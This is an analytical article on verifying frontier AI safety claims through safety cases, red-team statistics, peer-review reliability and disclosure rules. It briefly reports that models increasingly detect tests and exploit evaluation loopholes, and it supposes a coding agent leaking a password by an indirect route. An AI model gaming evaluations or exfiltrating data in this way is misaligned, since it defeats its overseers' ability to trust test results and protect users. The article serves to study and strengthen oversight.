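# Peer review, technical standards and formal verification as ways to check AI safety claims

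## What a safety claim says and what it takes to check it

A safety claim is a statement that a given AI system, used under given conditions, has a given safety property or keeps risk below a given level. For example, a developer may report that a new model refuses most harmful requests, that it gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, or that its safeguards are strong enough for release. Such claims matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when released. Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that regulators have begun to treat the tests behind these claims as their main evidence. Yet developers typically publish too little for an independent researcher to rerun those tests, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position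 paper by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Three of the ways older technical fields check claims of this kind could carry over to AI. In peer review and external review, independent experts examine the evidence for a claim and look for errors. Technical standards set out agreed requirements or test methods, and a company or an outside assessor checks a product or an organisation against them. Formal verification is a proof that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a precisely stated property under stated assumptions. How much each method can do depends on exactly what the developer has claimed.

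### The parts of a claim

A claim that someone else can check has five parts: the system and version it covers, the conditions of use, the property, the threshold, and the evidence. Published claims often leave some out, as in this example from Vishwarupe and colleagues: "External red team found no CBRN uplift above threshold." A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and CBRN uplift is the extra ability to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that a person would gain from the model.

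The sentence does not identify the system. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and they may test one that they have deliberately made less likely to refuse requests, to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. The version on sale may differ from the one tested. The sentence also omits the test conditions. A test can run offline or in the live product, with or without the filters, monitoring software and human staff used in deployment, and a result from one setup may not hold in another. The property is unclear as well, because uplift for a trained chemist is different from uplift for a novice.

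The threshold needs a value and a reason for that value. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise example, in which a risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that red-team summaries almost never come with the test protocol or the rationale for the threshold.

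Even a claim with exact figures can be unclear about its evidence. Kaur discusses the published documentation for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the documentation does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

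### Test scores and judgements of safety

"The model refuses 94% of the prompts in this set" is a descriptive claim, while "the model is safe enough to release" is normative because it adds a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Vishwarupe and colleagues count a claim as normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. The same 94% figure can therefore count as either kind of claim, depending on how the paper uses it. In each of their five examples, moving from the finding to a decision to release requires a further judgement.

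| Type of claim | Example, in outline | What a reader must also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public test set | The other 6% do little harm, and real requests resemble the test prompts |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% against the base model | A fifth of the base model's rate is low enough |
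| Red-team summary | External testers found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | The threshold is in the right place, and the testers had enough skill and time |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants (prompts written to get round its refusals) | Attackers will not find variants outside the set, or simply keep trying |
| Risk-card summary | The developer's own evaluation puts the risk to critical infrastructure at "low" | "Low" means the same to the developer as to the people who depend on the infrastructure |

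Reading a paper for its intent can miss a safety claim, since authors can drop the word "safe" and leave readers to draw the conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues try to catch such papers by also including any that report a test of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the headline finding. They care about the boundary because normative claims have the largest consequences but tend to come with the least material for checking them. They propose disclosure rules to reverse this pattern.

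### Verifiable claims and safety cases

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), an earlier report by a large group of researchers from universities, companies and civil society, defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. A claim can meet this definition without being provable. Formal verification seeks certainty about a technical statement, subject to its assumptions, but evidence can only make most claims about AI development more or less probable. Requiring claims to be falsifiable still excludes many of them. An inspector has something to look for when checking one of the developers' promises listed in the report, "we will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but almost nothing when checking another, a promise to act in line with society's interests.

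Brundage and colleagues also point out that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, whatever the method of checking, but people usually care about the general ones. For example, it is easier to show that a system performs well on one safety metric than to show that it is safe. To support a general claim, a developer must connect it to narrower claims and explain why together they are enough to support it. Engineers in other industries do this in a document called a safety case.

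A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope defines the system and its conditions of use, and the objectives specify the required property and its threshold. The arguments, which a bare claim lacks, explain why the evidence is enough to support the conclusion. In their sketch for a current frontier model, the top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They break this claim down by dangerous capability and use test results to show that the model lacks each one. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide. Readers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

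A safety case has to be about outcomes. On this account, a developer who states that the design follows the relevant standards, or that staff used the best available tests, must also explain why that makes the system safe enough. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Buhl and colleagues trace the wider use of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which cast doubt on the older practice of checking a plant or a vehicle against fixed design rules. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

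Safety engineers have a more specific criticism of current safety cases for AI. In other fields, a safety case develops with the system, from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues argue that those for frontier AI mostly cover a finished model at the point of release and amount to a report that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing before release as one step among many. The criticism is strong only if testing a finished system leaves a large gap in the evidence of safety, and for rare harms the size of that gap can be calculated.

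### Why testing alone is not enough

If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, a tester can set an upper bound on *p* by finding the value at which such a run would have had a 5% chance, the conventional cutoff. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this upper bound is about 3/*n*.

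Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when none appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects.

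To support a claim that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (Kaur gives the exact figure as 29,956). Public test sets are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that passes all of them has an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 in 174. Passing all 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined lowers the bound to 1 in 701. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

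The gap widens with the severity of the harm. At the illustrative threshold of 10⁻⁷ per year, the same arithmetic requires about 30 million system-years of operation without such an event. Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which is about certifying AI agents, cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini for the point that showing very small failure probabilities by testing takes very many trials.

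Testing is still useful, and Kaur argues against critics who say it isn't. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean trials are enough, and seven of the eight test sets are at least that large. Skilled attackers can also learn more per attempt than a fixed list of prompts can. If a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a failed campaign raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often, a passive test set would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to raise the odds as much. But the 90% and the 10% are invented for illustration. To measure the 90% figure, a laboratory has to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability, and almost none publish the result.

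The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they seldom are in real tests. Test writers often create families of prompts by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle the others well too. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,100 prompts provide about as much information as 620 independent ones. Developers' published results of zero can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several. One from OpenAI concerns repeated runs of a single task, one from Anthropic counts tasks with 30 attempts at each, and one for Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts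 succeeded. None of these counts can simply be used as *n* in the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator may not even mean that the testers saw no failures, since a small failure rate can round to zero.

More trials would fix some of these problems, but not a mismatch between the test and actual use, because the bound applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. If harm occurs on a kind of request that is rare in the test but common among customers, a test that finds no harm puts no limit on the rate of harm in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. A test that imitates attackers should differ from ordinary traffic, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare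 it with.

AI is also harder to test because, unlike a drug or a parachute, the system may respond to being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. For such a model, 30,000 clean trials measure how it behaves when it detects a test, and ten times as many would only measure the same thing more precisely. Any further assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence that the model could not tell that it was being tested, or barriers around the model that hold whatever it does.

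### A claim with four parts mixed together

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's computers. The company claims that the agent cannot send data outside an approved network and that its deployment carries a low risk of severe harm. This claim contains four assertions of different kinds.

Some safety claims are about ordinary software. An example is the claim that a model cannot connect to any address outside an approved network, because the program surrounding it blocks those connections. This claim covers every action the model might ever take, so no finite number of tests can establish it. A proof might, given assumptions about the operating system and the hardware.

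Another concerns what the agent does within the limits the software sets. The agent could copy a customer's password into a code file that an employee later publishes, and the password would leave the network without any forbidden connection. Whether the agent would do this depends on a trained model whose inner workings nobody wrote line by line. The evidence comes largely from tests, which have the weaknesses just described.

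The claim also depends on the company installing the version it checked, keeping the list of approved addresses up to date, reading the logs and stopping the agent when something looks wrong. Evidence that it does these things comes from records, interviews and inspections. This evidence goes out of date, since a company that follows its procedures in March may have dropped them by June.

The words "low" and "severe" express the remaining part of the claim, a judgement of acceptable risk. The company could make the claim easier to dispute by replacing them with numbers, as in the threshold of 10⁻⁷ per year. But no experiment or proof can settle which number is right, because that depends on how much risk the people exposed should have to bear, and for what benefit. Most initiatives to manage such risks are still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the company that sells the agent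 usually also decides what counts as low.

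## How reliable conference and journal peer review is

A developer that judges its own product has an interest in the result. Scientists deal with the same conflict through peer review, in which a conference or journal has other people judge a paper before publishing it. Machine-learning researchers rely mainly on conferences for this, and the disclosure rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would apply at one of them, NeurIPS. The rules' potential effect depends on how consistently reviewers judge papers and how many mistakes they find, both of which researchers have measured.

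### From submission to decision

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the 2021 round of NeurIPS, which they organised. Authors submitted anonymous papers by 28 May, with a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and societal impact. Each paper went to several unpaid reviewers and to an area chair, a researcher who helped choose the reviewers, led their discussion and recommended a decision. By 3 August, 99.7% of the papers had at least three reviews. Authors then had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across the conference and helped the four program chairs make the final decisions, which authors received on 28 September. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%).

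Reviewers assessed the paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance in writing, and scored it from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10. They also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, on a scale that the organisers worded without assuming careful checking. Reviewers who chose 3 ("fairly confident") declared that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details, and only those who chose 5 declared that they had.

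The form had no instruction to run the authors' code or repeat an experiment, and reviewers normally do neither. They would seldom have the time. In one trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), summarised in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent an average of just under two hours on a manuscript. In that time a reviewer can judge whether the reported results support the conclusion, but has to trust that the authors ran the experiment as described. If a company claims that its coding agent will not leak data, for example, a reviewer could notice that no test gave the agent a password to leak, but could not tell that the company had tested a different version from the one it sells.

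### Judging the same papers twice

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how far a decision depends on who happens to review the paper. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each paper, divided the reviewers at random between two copies, and did not tell them that a second copy existed.

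| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Expected disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, yet each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Both figures can be true because most submissions are rejected, so most of the agreement is on rejections. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of *N* papers and they disagree on a share *d*. Together they make 2*aN* acceptances, and each of the *dN* disagreements consists of one acceptance and one rejection. The other committee therefore contradicts a share *d*/(2*a*)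 of acceptances, which for 2021 is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 51%. If each committee had accepted half of the papers, the same disagreement rate would have affected only 23% of acceptances.

Two committees that decided at random would disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*) of papers, where *a* is the acceptance rate, and at the 2021 rate each would reject 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees' rates were about a third lower on both measures. The 2014 estimate is very imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could have been anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. The larger 2021 experiment gave nearly the same estimate, so "about half" is now better supported. Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but Beygelzimer and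 colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become more random.

Such experiments take a lot of work. The one in 2021 added about 10% to the committee's workload. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates the same randomness by simulating two committees with a statistical model of acceptance decisions. It covers the 2017 to 2025 rounds of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. With three reviews per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the 2021 figure from NeurIPS. This is encouraging, but two experiments at a different conference are only a limited check on the method.

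Prizes and prominent slots are even less informative. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A developer may cite such an honour to support a safety claim, but a second committee would probably not have given it.

### Why reviewers disagree

Much of the disagreement has little to do with whether a paper is correct. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers the two had disagreed on, and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they sided with their own committee, and in 7% with the other. The organisers received responses about only 99 of the 203 papers, and they suspect that more diligent chairs were more likely to answer.

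Cortes and Lawrence model each score as the sum of three terms: the quality that all the paper's reviewers perceive, the individual reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Across roughly 6,000 scores, the variances of these terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the organisers corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Such disagreement is understandable when reviewers are judging whether an idea is original or important. Experts might agree more often on a narrow factual claim, such as whether 520 prompts are enough to support a stated failure rate, so this share does not measure how likely a reviewer is to get a safety claim wrong.

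But some of the splits did concern errors. For some papers in 2021, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the duplicate review revealed a flaw they considered fatal. In a normal year, each paper has only one committee, so whether those four were published would have depended on which committee they got.

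Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which is the part of the procedure closest to a safety check. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers attributed this to uncertainty about which papers to flag, so clearer criteria might help.

Consistency also has limits as a goal. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based only on how many references they had. To find out whether reviewers are right, an experimenter needs papers whose faults are already known.

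### How many planted errors reviewers find

In a trial described in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. The median reviewer among the 221 who sent back a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

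The trial mainly tested two popular reforms, hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither detectably changed the number of weaknesses reviewers found. In the later journal article, Godlee et al. add that the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among reviewers who did not know who the authors were, though the confidence interval just reached the value for no difference.

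*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and sent all three to each reviewer over the study period. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that chance alone had not decided which patients got which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this basic fault, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend it.

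A paper usually has several reviewers, who together catch more errors than one would. If three reviewers work independently and each finds a given major error with probability 2.58/9, or 29%, the chance that all three miss it is 0.71³, or about 36%. The real chance is probably higher, because some errors are harder to see than others and reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same ones. All the reviewers will often miss the hardest errors. If a paper has several major errors, they are still likely to catch some and miss others.

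These trials measured only how often reviewers missed faults, not how often they objected to sound work. They also come from medicine, so the exact rates may not carry over to machine learning. But medical reviewers had some advantages over reviewers of AI safety claims. Clinical trials have had settled methods for decades, and a reviewer can learn a list of things that go wrong with them. Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI are much newer, and experts still disagree about what a good one looks like.

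In trials, training reviewers has improved their work little, if at all. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-study package, and both had only small effects on the number of errors reviewers found. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training, mentoring or feedback, with 616 reviewers, and finds no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied widely between trials, so a modest benefit remains possible.

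### Growing conferences and AI help for reviewers

NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers in 2014 and more than 8,000 in 2021. Based on the numbers of papers and reviews, each reviewer handled about four papers in 2014 and between three and four in 2021, so the organisers kept up with the growth in submissions by recruiting more reviewers. Submissions in the field have kept rising, and ICLR alone received 11,603 in 2025. A conference of that size needs tens of thousands of reviews within a few weeks, and some will be vague or careless.

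Language models could help by criticising the reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial of the Review Feedback Agent, a language model program, at ICLR 2025. The organisers randomly selected reviews to receive feedback. The agent checked each comment in those reviews for certain kinds of problem and posted suggestions an hour after the review was submitted. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the suggestions and could revise their review or ignore them, but the agent could not change the review itself. It gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews.

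The reviews that received feedback were chosen at random, so the organisers could attribute later differences between the groups to the agent. They wanted to reduce the number of uninformative reviews. For example, feedback might lead a reviewer who had called a paper's experiments "weak" to name the missing experiment, which would help the authors. But a clear, specific review can still be wrong or miss a paper's main flaw. To find out whether feedback helps reviewers catch more errors, the organisers would also have to plant errors in papers, as the medical journals did.

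The calculation above assumes that the three reviewers miss different things. If all three let the same language model write their reviews, they would tend to miss the same errors as the model, and those errors could get past the whole committee. Committees would also agree with each other more often, so an experiment like those at NeurIPS would show an improvement. The warning from Cortes and Lawrence about consistency therefore applies more strongly to these committees than to human ones.

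### Safety claims that never reach a reviewer

Peer review covers only papers that someone submits, and developers publish most of their safety claims in system cards instead, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. The company decides what goes into the card and when it appears, and no editor can ask for another experiment or refuse to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and note that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

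System cards cite peer-reviewed research, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, and several widely used methods for training models to behave well appeared at or around NeurIPS. These citations can give a card more authority than it deserves. Reviewers may have assessed the paper that introduced a test, but they have not assessed how the company used that test on its new model or what it concluded from the score.

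Outsiders do examine some of these claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and the UK government's AI Security Institute and the British research centre CETaS published their own evaluations. But Anthropic kept key sections of the risk assessment confidential, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure currently available.

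Drug companies once did something similar. In a study also included in the 1997 Peer Review Congress abstracts, Andrew Herxheimer looked at 95 advertisements in magazines for British doctors and found that 25 cited unpublished material, mostly as "data on file". He wrote to the companies for copies. Much of what they sent was incomplete, often only a summary that nobody could evaluate critically, and three companies marked their material confidential. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because regulators had already reviewed trials of many of these medicines and because a system card usually contains far more detail than an advertisement.

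Research on how to argue that an AI system is safe has also largely bypassed peer review. Feakins and colleagues list work on safety cases for frontier AI from the AI Security Institute, the research organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and AI companies, along with work cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, and found that none of it had been formally peer reviewed. The list is illustrative, so reviewed work may exist elsewhere. They think this is probably because the field moves quickly, which is plausible given that NeurIPS took four months to reach a decision in 2021, too long for a review to inform a release planned for the next month.

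The lack of review has had consequences. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential 2024 paper that recommended examining a second document, a "risk case", alongside each safety case. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cited the recommendation. But Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. A safety engineer could have pointed this out before others repeated the idea, but a typical machine-learning reviewer probably could not, which is one reason to want specialist reviewers for safety cases.

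### The case for peer review

*Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, quotes Drummond Rennie, then deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, as saying that "if peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market". The experiments give him some support, but they mostly measure whether reviewers agree and whether they catch every error, and peer review can do badly on both measures and still be better than no review.

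Reviewers are fairly good at recognising weak papers. In 2021 a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, so a rejection is much more stable than an acceptance. Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 submissions seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but real one among the rejected papers that could be traced (0.22). Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, the most cited of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence more than truth, so this is indirect evidence at best.

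Peer review is also easy to get around. Of the 1,264 rejected papers, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other conferences and journals. Many deserved to be published, since a rejection can be bad luck. But researchers can also resubmit a flawed paper until a lenient committee accepts it, and a company can put a rejected paper on its website. Acceptance by a conference is therefore weaker evidence for a safety claim when readers do not know how many others rejected the paper.

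Better evidence for peer review comes from comparing papers before and after it. Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff, in another of the 1997 congress abstracts, compared the submitted and published versions of seven articles in a medical journal and found 206 substantive changes. Authors and editors made 46% of them because the paper gave too little information, and only 7% to correct inaccuracies. Authors had often left out the limitations of their work. This is a tiny sample from one journal, but together with the planted-error trials it suggests that review does more to fill gaps in a paper than to find its mistakes. Many published safety claims have such gaps, like a missing model version or a threshold with no rationale, and a reviewer can notice them without rerunning anything.

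The choice of reviewer also seems to matter. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* reports a randomised trial in which adding an expert in research methods to the reviewers improved the final papers, as judged by people who did not know which papers had received the extra review. Suggesting reporting checklists to the reviewers had no significant effect, though the researchers could not tell whether anyone had used them. Together with the poor results of short training courses, this suggests that a conference that wants better reviews of safety claims should recruit people who already know how to test such claims.

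Peer review also leaves a public record that critics can use. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a critic can see which objections the authors have already answered. Published papers are hard to correct, because researchers get little credit for doing so and conferences offer few places to publish a refutation. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Such a track would suit safety claims, because a flaw may be found only after the model is in wide use. Vishwarupe and colleagues see their own disclosure rules as a complement to the track, since claims that reviewers can check before publication will need fewer corrections afterwards. The track would also depend on something like those rules, because a critic who has only a summary of a test can question the result but not refute it.

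## What developers must disclose before a safety claim can be reviewed

A critic can refute a safety claim only by repeating the test behind it or inspecting how the developer ran it. Both require the test's artefacts, meaning the prompts, code, scoring rules, data or model access needed to check the result. Which artefacts are needed depends on the claim.

If a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a reviewer needs the prompts themselves, because a model can refuse crude requests and still answer disguised ones. The reviewer needs the scoring rules just as much, because when a model apologises and then gives half of the requested instructions, one grader might record a refusal and another a harmful answer. If the grader is a second language model, the reviewer also needs the grading instructions it received.

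If a developer claims that a model falls below a threshold for a dangerous capability, the reviewer must also know how hard the testers tried to bring out that capability. A model that fails with one attempt and no tools might succeed with ten attempts and a search engine. An overall rating such as "low risk" depends on someone's judgement of several tests, so the reviewer needs to know who the raters were and which criteria they applied.

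| Claim | What a reviewer needs | What developers usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | Prompts, grading method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to graders, reason for the threshold |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Jailbreak prompts, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreak prompts, scoring rules |
| Training made the model less toxic | Training settings, the reward model (which scored responses during training), test code, the model before this training | Reward model, test code |
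| Red team found no dangerous capability above a threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Test protocol, reason for the threshold |
| Overall risk rating | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Details of the method, access for outsiders, testers from outside the company |

The table condenses an analysis by Vishwarupe and colleagues, who give no count of documents to support the last column.

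### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model as of May 2025. It counted a test as reproducible only if the company had published the code and prompts.

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat them | 2 |
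| Results of risk tests, by the release date | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat them | 1 (IBM) |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Evidence that safeguards in the model work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to check that evidence | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

Companies publish capability results much more readily than risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that high capability scores help sell a product, while a documented risk could help someone sue. Reviewers also need to know whether a model saw a test's questions during training, because it may then answer them from memory. With a refusal test, this can make the model look safer than it is.

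The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Much of this fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several others stricter. The mix of companies also changed. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. For the eight companies whose exact change the paper gives, scores fell by about six points on average, a third of the fall in the overall average.

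Some companies did become less open. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 explained how the company detected and banned users who broke its rules, but the equivalent document for o3, a 2025 model, has much less detail on enforcement. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. For safety claims, however, there is better evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 than that it had declined, because the overall score also covers matters such as water use and the cost of training. The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, treats it as current.

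### Two checklists for reporting a test

A developer that wanted to disclose more could follow a reporting checklist such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for evaluations of any kind. An audit card records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The evaluators also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. STREAM suits a specialist checking a single biological test, while an audit card helps a reader judge whether the testers had enough skill, access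 and independence to find a problem and report it.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 existing reports on how much of this information they contained, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. Developers and outside evaluators had published the reports between 2023 and early 2025. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and for what the evaluators had tested (1.25). Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on the evaluators' access to the model, and 17 had nothing on how the company had chosen or paid the evaluators. Scores varied even within one company, with four Google documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. For example, disclosing that there was no review, and explaining why, is enough for full marks on that item.

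*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. Every report in both comparisons came out before the checklist it was compared with, so neither comparison can show whether a checklist changes what developers publish.

### Review without public release

Some artefacts, such as detailed questions about growing a pathogen, would be dangerous to publish. Computer scientists have a precedent for checking material that authors cannot release. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes research, awards papers badges that show whether their artefacts are publicly available, whether reviewers have examined them, and whether someone has validated the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that authors can show proprietary material to reviewers without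 releasing it. Readers can then see from the badge what kind of check took place.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to do something similar for safety claims about frontier models. Their rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a threshold the EU's AI Act also uses) and to any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous capabilities. Authors would attach a claim inventory. For each safety claim, they would list the artefacts a reviewer needs, propose who should see them, and describe sources of uncertainty, such as changes to the model since the test.

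The inventory would include a scope statement giving the model version, the test conditions and the reasons results might differ in use. If the statement were missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited, however much material the authors released. They would also flag any numerical safety claim that lacked a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty.

Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

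| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, model version and instructions, all public | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | The artefacts, to a panel or approved auditors; a public summary and reasons for the secrecy | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
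| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can check it | Background only, and no conclusion that the model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The restricted tier labels what authors disclosed and limits what they may conclude. They can mention a finding that nobody else has checked, but NeurIPS would not accept an empirical safety paper whose main result depended on it.

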